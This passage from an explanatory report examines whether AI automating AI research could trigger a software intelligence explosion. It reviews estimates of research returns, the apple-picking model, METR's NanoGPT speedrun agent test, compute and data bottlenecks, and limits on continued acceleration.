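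In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI used a more sophisticated statistical method and measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table gives their central estimates, as Forethought reports them. The last two columns follow from r if twice the effort brings twice the progress. The last column also assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

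| Field | r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 1.9 times | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 1.5 times | 23% shorter |
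| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.2 times | 39% shorter |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, the 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Progress would slow down at the bottom of that range and accelerate quickly at the top. The image recognition estimate measures how efficiently models train, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute they need to run.

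### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson start from the estimate of r = 1.4 for image recognition and mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis in which r for language models is at least as high. They then adjust r upward twice. Improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model, giving it tools or making it produce text faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. They arrive at a range of roughly 1 to 4.

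They then lower this estimate to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing during past progress, and progress might be slower on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last at 0.5, and about 30 percent less time than the last at 2. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates the research and people do not prevent it.

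The upward adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they could count some progress without the effort behind it. For example, r would be too high if an adjustment added the gains from better fine-tuning methods to software progress, but the count of researchers still left out the people who invented those methods.

Forethought also makes a much broader comparison. The typical family of computer algorithms has improved by about 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 percent a year. The ratio of these rates gives an r of around 4. Eth and Davidson urge particular caution about this estimate, since most programmers do not invent algorithms. Nearly half of the families they considered had hardly improved.

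### How fast software improves and who counts as a researcher

Estimates of r for language models depend heavily on how fast their software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list four estimates of how much less computing power a given ability needs each year:

- Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), estimate a gain of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. They count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.
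- Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimate 3 times a year, also for pretraining.
- Parker Whitfill and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimate 3.5 times a year for all stages together.
- Ho, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), estimates 10 times a year for all stages.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Total staff at the leading developers has grown about two- to threefold a year, but growth might be much slower in a broader count that includes universities. The table gives r for each combination.

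| Yearly software gain | Effort grows 1.5 times a year | Effort grows 2 times | Effort grows 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If software improves tenfold a year, r is well above 1 in every column. If it improves threefold, which was the standard estimate for years, whether r is above 1 depends on who counts as a researcher.

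There is no clean way to measure research effort. A developer's staff includes lawyers and salespeople, and if their numbers grow faster than the number of researchers, total headcount will overstate the growth of research effort and the estimate of r will be too low. Counting only company staff also leaves out people whose work the companies use. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came from research on image recognition. But most academic papers have no effect on language models, so counting every academic would include too many people. The average researcher may also have become less able as the field expanded, in which case effective effort has grown more slowly than headcount.

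The tenfold estimate needs especially careful interpretation because AI has begun to supply some of the research effort. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. With a tenfold software gain, r would be about 1.4 if this made total research effort grow fivefold a year, and 1 if effort grew tenfold. Combining the newest software figure with staff growth from 2023 to 2025 would overstate the likelihood of an explosion.

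These estimates are enough to reject the claim that diminishing returns obviously rule out an explosion. They can't show that r is above 1, because changing one uncertain input within a reasonable range often reverses the result.

### The apple-picking model

All these estimates also assume that AI labour finds ideas in the same way as the human labour in the historical data. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) drop this assumption in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which represents ideas as apples on a tree. An AI agent is a cheap, quick robot that can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach every branch.

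Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. With H dollars spent on people and A dollars on agents, and with m and n for the rates at which a dollar's worth of each finds apples,

share of apples left = h × e^(−mH − nA) + (1 − h) × e^(−mH)

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick. The second represents the high apples, which only people can pick, so spending on agents does not affect it.

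Suppose people find 10 percent of the remaining apples for every $1,000, compounded continuously, while agents can reach only 30 percent of the apples but find those ten times as fast for the same money. Spending $3,000 on agents picks about 28 percent of the tree, and spending it on people picks 26 percent. Doubling the budget raises the agents' share only to 30 percent, but the people's share to 45 percent. Agents can therefore match people at one budget and do much worse at twice that budget. A sensible developer would stop paying for agents after about $1,350 and spend the rest on people.

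The growth models treat better AI as a permanent increase in research effort, whereas in the apple-picking model each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress, after which research returns to the pace people can sustain. Real progress would look smoother, because developers release new models often, people use AI in their own work, and each human discovery can make easy improvements available to agents.

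Cunningham and Shetty collect examples that fit this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes, kept about 20 and cut the training time by around 11 percent. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. The mathematician Terence Tao has described a similar slowdown on the open problems left by Paul Erdős, after AI had helped solve about 50 and some 600 remained.

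The same model can produce self-sustaining progress if the robot grows taller by eating the apples. The outcome then depends on how many apples are just above its reach. If growing one centimetre lets it reach enough apples to grow more than another centimetre, each generation improves by more than the last. If there are too few apples at that height, growth stalls until people pick enough of the higher ones. No single value of r can describe this, because an AI could progress quickly through one part of the tree and get stuck in the next.

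The model is most useful for the period before AI can do everything a human researcher can. After that, AI is no longer limited to the easier problems, so it doesn't face a special shortage of problems it can solve. The question is then the usual one of whether r is high enough for the growth of AI labour to outpace diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty are also unsure how long a task agents can handle. In one passage they estimate that agents in March 2026 could do tasks that take a professional about a week, and in another they put it at about a month.

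### What more spending on agents buys

In a July 2026 study, METR (2026) tried to measure this reach on a real research problem. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make the same progress. The agent would make more progress than the researchers on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two of the most prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR concluded that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500.

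METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent, whereas $10,000 of human labour would have cut it by about 4 percent.

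The horizons depend strongly on what human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Returns diminished much faster for the agents than for people. For the newer models, each further gain of roughly the same size cost about twice as much as the one before. METR attributes some of the cost to its own set-up, in which agents ran far too many experiments, but it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the final gains much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas, though he described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

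These results fit the apple-picking model well, but METR tested agents working alone on one small problem. People and agents working together might do much better than either alone. The starting record also included some improvements that AI had found, which would have left fewer for these agents to find.

More surprisingly, human contributors needed about the same effort for each 1 percent improvement as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Contributors said good ideas were running out, but their better tools and intuitions made up for it. Taken literally, this constant effort means that β is close to zero and r is very large.

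METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the contest's earlier history supports that doubt. Until about the nineteenth record, contributors mostly borrowed techniques that others had invented, and a 1 percent improvement cost about $200. Once they had to invent their own, the cost rose about twelvefold.

The same data can give a low r. Since the nineteenth record, the total spent on human labour has risen from about $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings, while training has become about 2.3 times as fast, or 1.2 doublings. Forethought defines r as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, so these figures give an r of about 0.5. This is too low, because the first $50,000 leaves out years of outside research behind the imported techniques. The contest's data don't show whether r is above 1, even with a public record of every improvement,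 so estimates for whole companies deserve even less confidence.

### Smarter researchers and more researchers

Most estimates of r treat progress as an increase in the number of researchers, but better software can also make each AI researcher smarter. In the apple-picking model, more robots of the same height only strip the low branches sooner, while a taller robot can reach apples that no number of short ones could pick. How quickly researchers run out of ideas therefore depends on how many they are capable of finding, although Thorstad is right that smarter researchers don't make the ideas themselves any easier.

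Cunningham and colleagues give a rough way to compare making AI more intelligent with running more copies of it. Their figures, based on a 2023 study by Epoch AI, imply that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index helps as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. They also estimate that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points when the developer uses the gain to train a better model. Together, these figures suggest that using one doubling this way has the same effect as multiplying the AI workforce by between 2.0 and 3.9, whereas using it to run more copies would only double the workforce.

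If AI did all the research and the better model cost no more to run, acceleration might then require an r of somewhere from about 0.5 to about 1. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the comparison is out of date and combines two studies that covered different tasks and different generations of models. A more capable model may also be larger and more expensive to run, which would cancel some of the benefit.

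The bottlenecks that limit partial automation also limit the value of a smarter researcher. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, economist Benjamin Jones (2025) quantifies the "marginal returns to intelligence" with a model in which AI's effect on a field depends partly on how severe the field's bottlenecks are.

Greater intelligence may also reduce the waste that λ measures, since one researcher who is ten times as productive as the average can't duplicate a colleague's work the way ten average researchers can. But copies of a single model could waste even more effort than a human team. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, and most were different combinations of the same few settings.

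The same test provides the clearest evidence that greater intelligence can achieve things that extra labour can't. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 soon stopped finding even apparent improvements, and spending more on them did not help. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 started from the same record and were still finding real improvements after thousands of dollars of spending. METR ran each model only once at this scale, and the gains were small, but the newer models seem to have found ideas that the older ones could not.

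## Whether chips, experiments and data would limit progress

The AI agents in METR's test could propose hundreds of changes to a training method, but they had to run each one on chips to find out whether it worked. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a useful test takes 1,000 of them for a day. The developer can then run 100 tests a day. If 50,000 AI researchers each think of one idea worth testing, testing them all will take 500 days. In the meantime, most of the AI researchers can do little except decide which ideas to test first.

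The developer can't quickly solve this by buying more chips. Revenue from AI could eventually pay for them, but new factories take years to build, and a software intelligence explosion by definition runs on the chips that already exist. Those chips also have to run the AIs doing the research, so adding more of them leaves less computing power for experiments.

The growth model used so far assumes that experiments keep up with labour, and newer models often make the same assumption. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the chips that run automated researchers and sets aside the possibility that experiment compute could limit progress.

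### When labour has a weight of one third

The simplest way to include experiments is to make research effort a weighted product of labour, L, and experiment compute, K:

research effort = L^(1/3) × K^(2/3)

Here labour has a weight of one third. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26 percent. A developer would need eight times as much labour to double effort with the same chips.

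With this bottleneck, growth accelerates on fixed chips only if the original r is above 3. When software efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers, but research effort rises by only a third of a doubling, so the effective r is a third of the original. An r of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and growth slows down. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, each doubling of efficiency would take 13 percent less time than the last without the bottleneck, but 15 percent more time with it.

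Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made this correction in 2025, using figures for OpenAI. They estimated that computing took between 59 and 75 percent of research spending, so they gave it a weight of two thirds. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7 times and its staff about 2.3 times, while software efficiency roughly tripled. These figures give an r slightly below 1, which the correction reduces to about 0.3. Their other estimates, based on the number of published papers, had central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but these also fall below 1 after the correction.

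Even the highest recent estimate of software progress would not reverse the result. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, r would be about 2 before the correction and 0.7 after it.

However, the correction depends heavily on labour's weight. Eth and Davidson's adjustment for computing power halved their range for r. A weight of one half would have the same effect, and would put the threshold at an r of 2. The spending shares come from a period when people did the labour, and nobody knows whether the same weights would hold if AI did it.

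Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data and models too weak to settle the question and want experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and use controlled comparisons to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Few organisations could test methods in large runs properly, because that would require a training run as large as those of the leading developers.

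Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If λ is 1 and labour's weight is one third, the answers should be about 26 percent for researchers, 59 percent for computing and 100 percent for both. Managers' guesses would be poor evidence, but better than spending shares alone.

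### A ceiling on the speed of research

With a weighted product, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Economists also use a more general formula in which it may not, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights, it is

speed of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K and L are measured relative to their present levels. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the formula becomes a weighted product. Below zero, the inputs are complements, so research needs both. If chips stay fixed and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

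| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last four columns show how many times faster research would go on the same chips. At ρ = −0.4, even an infinite number of AI researchers would make it only 5.7 times faster. The first tenfold increase in labour speeds up research by a fairly similar amount in every row, so it would be hard to tell from the early months of automation how large the maximum speed-up was.

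Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present speed. He also quotes an argument from Epoch AI, which used a ρ estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing to conclude that any software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

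Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI reached that figure, but the formula can produce it. Growth accelerates only while r times labour's current weight exceeds 1, and that weight shrinks as labour becomes abundant. Suppose r is 3 and labour starts with a weight of one half. Acceleration then stops once labour has grown 5.7-fold if ρ is −0.4, or 32-fold if ρ is −0.2. With the same starting weight but r below 2, growth never accelerates.

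The ceilings also depend on the starting weights. If labour's weight is one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls from 5.7 to about 2.8.

### What developers' spending shows

Factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, so it would be better to measure substitution in AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to do this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covered one company in one year.

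Whitfill and Wu first worked out what different elasticities of substitution between labour and computing would imply. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and the usual condition that r must be greater than 1 applies. If it is below 1, growth can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

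Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of computing, then a company that keeps its costs down will follow

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If a company responds by buying so much more of it that computing takes a larger share of the budget, σ is above 1. If computing's share falls, σ is below 1.

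When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in raw calculations, they got a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing looked like very good substitutes. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

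The two versions disagree because they use different prices for computing. The price of a single calculation fell sharply, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. That would be expected if computing became cheaper and could substitute for labor, or if it became more expensive and the two were complements.

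Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and prices:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but with that set of prices the estimate is 0.89. Because this is below 1, even the optimistic version no longer shows that labour and computing are substitutes.

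The second version has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption held constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also seems to vary between companies. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took more than twice as large a share of compute at MiniMax as at OpenAI.

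There is still some reason to take the second version seriously, because adjusting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate. That should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair. The study mainly shows that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

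### Replies to the compute bottleneck

Davidson thinks labour can replace computing more easily in AI research than in manufacturing, for several reasons. The economists' estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to measure short-run effects. Estimates over longer periods are closer to ρ = 0, and Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, although they might need experiments to find the best way to do it.

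A reader of Davidson's essay showed that the formula gives strange results when an input changes enormously. The reader imagined a company with the staff of a leading AI developer, but whose only computer is a person with an abacus. Because the formula gives equal weight to labour and computing, at ρ = −0.4 it implies that replacing the abacus with every chip in the world would make research at most 5.7 times as fast. Davidson replied that this company would not start with equal weights, because extra researchers would be worth almost nothing to it. His reply answers the objection, but it limits the formula to changes that start from a point where both inputs are useful.

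The history of AI is a harder test. The same reader estimated that the computing available for experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after 2012, while research labour grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the two had equal weights in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to computing that doubling the chips would speed up research by only about 1 percent. If that were true, developers would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on experiments. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed much less.

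His most important reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a test that took 1,000 chips for a day takes 500, so the developer can run twice as many tests and twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and so does research effort, whatever the value of ρ. As in the simple model, growth accelerates whenever r is above 1.

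This reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better algorithms might let a developer repeat last year's experiments with half the computing power, but those experiments may be too small to answer questions about this year's models. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to draw conclusions from ever smaller tests. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. That is good evidence that progress does not need a constant number of such experiments, but growing computing power may have sustained progress in other ways.

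Smarter researchers would also get more out of each test, because they could choose better ideas, design more informative experiments and stop failures early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be, with the same chips, if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its typical one. Their median answer was 6 times. This is above the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, even without any AI more able than the best people. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the economists' estimates contain no information about more intelligent workers.

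Some improvements, such as better tools for a finished model, may also need few large experiments. Davidson compares the CES formula to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, whereas developers need only one good way to improve AI and can choose the one that depends least on chips. This helps if each method can yield large enough gains, but better tools might double an AI researcher's productivity and then offer no further improvement.

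Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so chips would not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The table's results for these two values, however, differ threefold once labour has grown a thousandfold. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

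### The time it takes to train a model

A developer with plenty of chips would still have to wait for training runs to finish. Suppose each model takes 90 days to train and software efficiency quadruples from one model to the next. Five generations would raise effective training compute about a thousandfold, but training them would take 450 days, however quickly the AI researchers worked.

The developer could use part of each gain to shorten the next run. With software four times as efficient, it could train the next model with twice the effective compute in half the time. A thousandfold increase would then take ten generations, but the runs would last 45 days, 22.5 days, 11.25 days and so on, less than 90 days in total. But the tenth run would last about two hours, and researchers would have had almost no time to find the improvements used in it. If no run could be shorter than a week, all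 ten would take about 128 days.

A minimum length for training runs therefore still allows a very large gain in a few months. AI researchers could also improve between runs, because several improvements Eth and Davidson count, such as fine-tuning a finished model and giving it tools, do not require training a new model from scratch.

Experiments that depend on one another cause a similar delay. If a line of research needs 20 experiments in a row and each takes three days, it will take 60 days no matter how many researchers and chips are available. Researchers can shorten it only by making the experiments faster or running fewer of them. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones model has no such delay, so it implies that a large enough increase in the number of researchers could produce any amount of progress almost immediately.

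### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Davidson's reply about experiments needing less computing is strongest if a better algorithm saves the same share of computing in large and small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most valuable algorithms of the past decade probably did not save the same share in both.

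Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older ones to measure how much computing each improvement had saved. Most had saved less than half. Together, the improvements, including the change to the Transformer from an older type of network called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with other papers' estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100 times.

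They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If the trend continued up to the size of training runs in 2023, the Transformer would be hundreds of times as efficient.

A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text was another improvement that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at the scale of 2023. Measured logarithmically, the change of network and the better rule account for 88 percent of that gain.

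This matters for r because it means some measured software progress came from growth in computing power. A developer with a fixed number of chips would keep the gains it had already made, but its existing algorithms would stop becoming more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year for developers whose training runs kept growing. At one very small scale, it may have grown only 20-fold over ten years, or about 35 percent a year. If research effort doubled every year, r would be about 1.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

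A fixed supply of chips could also make it harder to recognise good ideas. An algorithm that would greatly improve a very large model might not help a small one, or might even make it worse, so a laboratory that could run only small tests would reject it.

These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would become a large one at the scale used in 2023. Researchers have also spent far less time learning to train large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the real gap between them may be narrower. The study covers methods only up to 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

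In an appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs and use an extreme example to show what that could mean. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that

AI capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing, because there isn't enough computing to make use of the better algorithms. In this case, even a large number of AI researchers couldn't raise capability further by improving algorithms alone.

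But they also offer another explanation for the findings. Developers expected to have more computing every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would work well at larger scales. They could not have tested or used an algorithm that needed a thousand times more computing than anyone could afford. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that made better use of the same chips, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Economists call this "directed technical change".

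The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support. Contributors using a fixed set of eight chips achieved roughly the same gain in about two years that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small training runs over a decade. They borrowed much of the early progress from elsewhere, but the contest shows that people can find many improvements at a fixed scale when they look for them.

Past data can't show how much developers would find if every laboratory did the same. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the question people ultimately care about, whether better algorithms could lead to a takeoff on a fixed amount of computing, from narrower questions that researchers can test. A laboratory could get closer to an answer by asking AI researchers to improve a model of fixed size for several months and checking whether the gains continued and also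 worked in larger models.

### Whether better data is a separate limit

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that software progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If most of that progress comes from data, AI systems that are very good at inventing algorithms may still make little progress.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress has come from better data. In his experience, few purely algorithmic improvements have been very important in recent years. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and both depend on having the right data. He considers most other algorithmic improvements tiny compared with the effect of better data.

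Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a similar idea at small scale. They swapped GPT-2's 2019 design for that of a much newer open model, swapped old training text for new, and compared the effects of the two changes. The old text, about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer collections cover far more of the internet, and their makers use trained models to predict which pages will be most useful. Taken at face value, the results suggest that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, although Patel and Han call this a naive interpretation.

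Gundlach and colleagues attribute much less progress to data. Based on other research rather than their own tests, they estimate that better data had made training at most about 3 times as efficient, a figure they consider highly uncertain. They also measured how well models predict text, which may miss some of the gains in practical ability that come from better data. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

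The data shortage that Benthall describes also involves quality, since a biased sample of text can make a system's predictions worse. He says his argument does not decisively rule out an explosion, because how quickly new data gets harder to find depends on the system's surroundings.

AI research is unusually convenient for an AI to do because it can interact with the models it studies without leaving the data centre. It can train a model, measure the result and use that result as new data. This data is neither scarce nor biased in the way that old text may be, but collecting it takes chips, so the supply of data for this kind of research depends mostly on compute.

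AI systems could also do much of the work that people now do on training data. They can filter text, write programming problems and build the simulated tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers can gain from better filtering only once, but that the supply of data for later stages of training could grow more easily. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If that continues, a fixed collection of text would become more valuable as algorithms improve.

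Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after looking for the strongest reasons to expect the opposite. One is that AI might need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought expects such shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but doubts they would stop it from accelerating.

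The need for examples of every job is also a much greater obstacle to automating the whole economy than to automating AI research. AI developers already record their code, experiments and results, and a computer can score many of the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could surpass people at improving algorithms while a lack of data held it back in other practical work. For example, an AI could learn to train models far better than any person but still have to wait years for the results of a drug trial.

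## How long a fall in difficulty could last

Even if progress gets easier around crossover, it may not stay easy all the way to superintelligence. The growth model can't be used to predict whether it will, because r is constant in the model. Software that has become a thousand times as efficient might be much harder to improve. If r falls below 1, an acceleration that has already started will end.

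Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how much a small gain in AI capability speeds up later research and how much harder it makes further progress. If the ratio of the speedup to the added difficulty is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In one version of his model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods, and the ratio shrinks in proportion to the distance left. A ratio that starts at 2 would therefore fall to 1 halfway to the limit, and gains would stop growing from cycle to cycle. A major discovery could move the limit further away, so the result applies only to one set of methods.

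### Low ceilings

Some kinds of software improvement have very little room left. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that does one type of calculation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 percent efficiency, even a perfect replacement can only be twice as fast. An AI might find that replacement in an afternoon, and its developers might conclude that kernels had become easy to improve, but that kernel could not be made any faster. When Claude made Anthropic's test code 52 times as fast, the code must have started at less than 2 percent of the speed it could reach.

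Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Nobody knows how far AI software as a whole can improve, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible limits. The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program running on the same chips. Training data might lack the information certain skills require. Progress could also stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of Bostrom's strong superintelligence.

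AI's ability would probably keep growing after its growth stops accelerating. As AI takes over research, each round of improvement takes less time, so the growth rate rises until the rounds can't get any shorter. If each round still multiplies ability by about the same factor, growth becomes exponential, at a much faster rate than people achieved, and slows only when ability nears the ceiling.

### Parts of the process that AI can't improve

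Amdahl's law applies to computing power as well as to researchers' time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training that used to take 100 units of computing power would still take 50.05, so the total gain would be just under a factor of two. Another thousandfold gain in the same process would save less than a tenth of a unit.

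Cunningham and colleagues work out when overall progress would keep accelerating in a case like this. Their condition, in words, is

feedback + change in pass-through > 1

Feedback is the percentage by which the pace of improvement in the AI-assisted process rises when that process becomes 1 percent more efficient. Pass-through is the percentage by which the same gain raises overall efficiency. In the example, pass-through starts at half a percent and falls to a thousandth of a percent after the thousandfold gain. The second term in the condition is the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in the process changes pass-through. It starts at −0.5 and approaches −1, so feedback has to exceed 1.5 at first and nearly 2 later. Feedback also weakens, because further gains in the process barely improve the AI.

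This requirement is demanding. With the values of λ and β from the accelerating version of the tenfold speed-up example (0.6 and 0.5), overall progress accelerates only while the process that AI can improve takes more than about 94 percent of the computing power. If that process starts at 99 percent, acceleration ends once it has become 6.6 times as efficient. Overall efficiency still rises after that, but more and more slowly, and it can never exceed 100 times its starting level.

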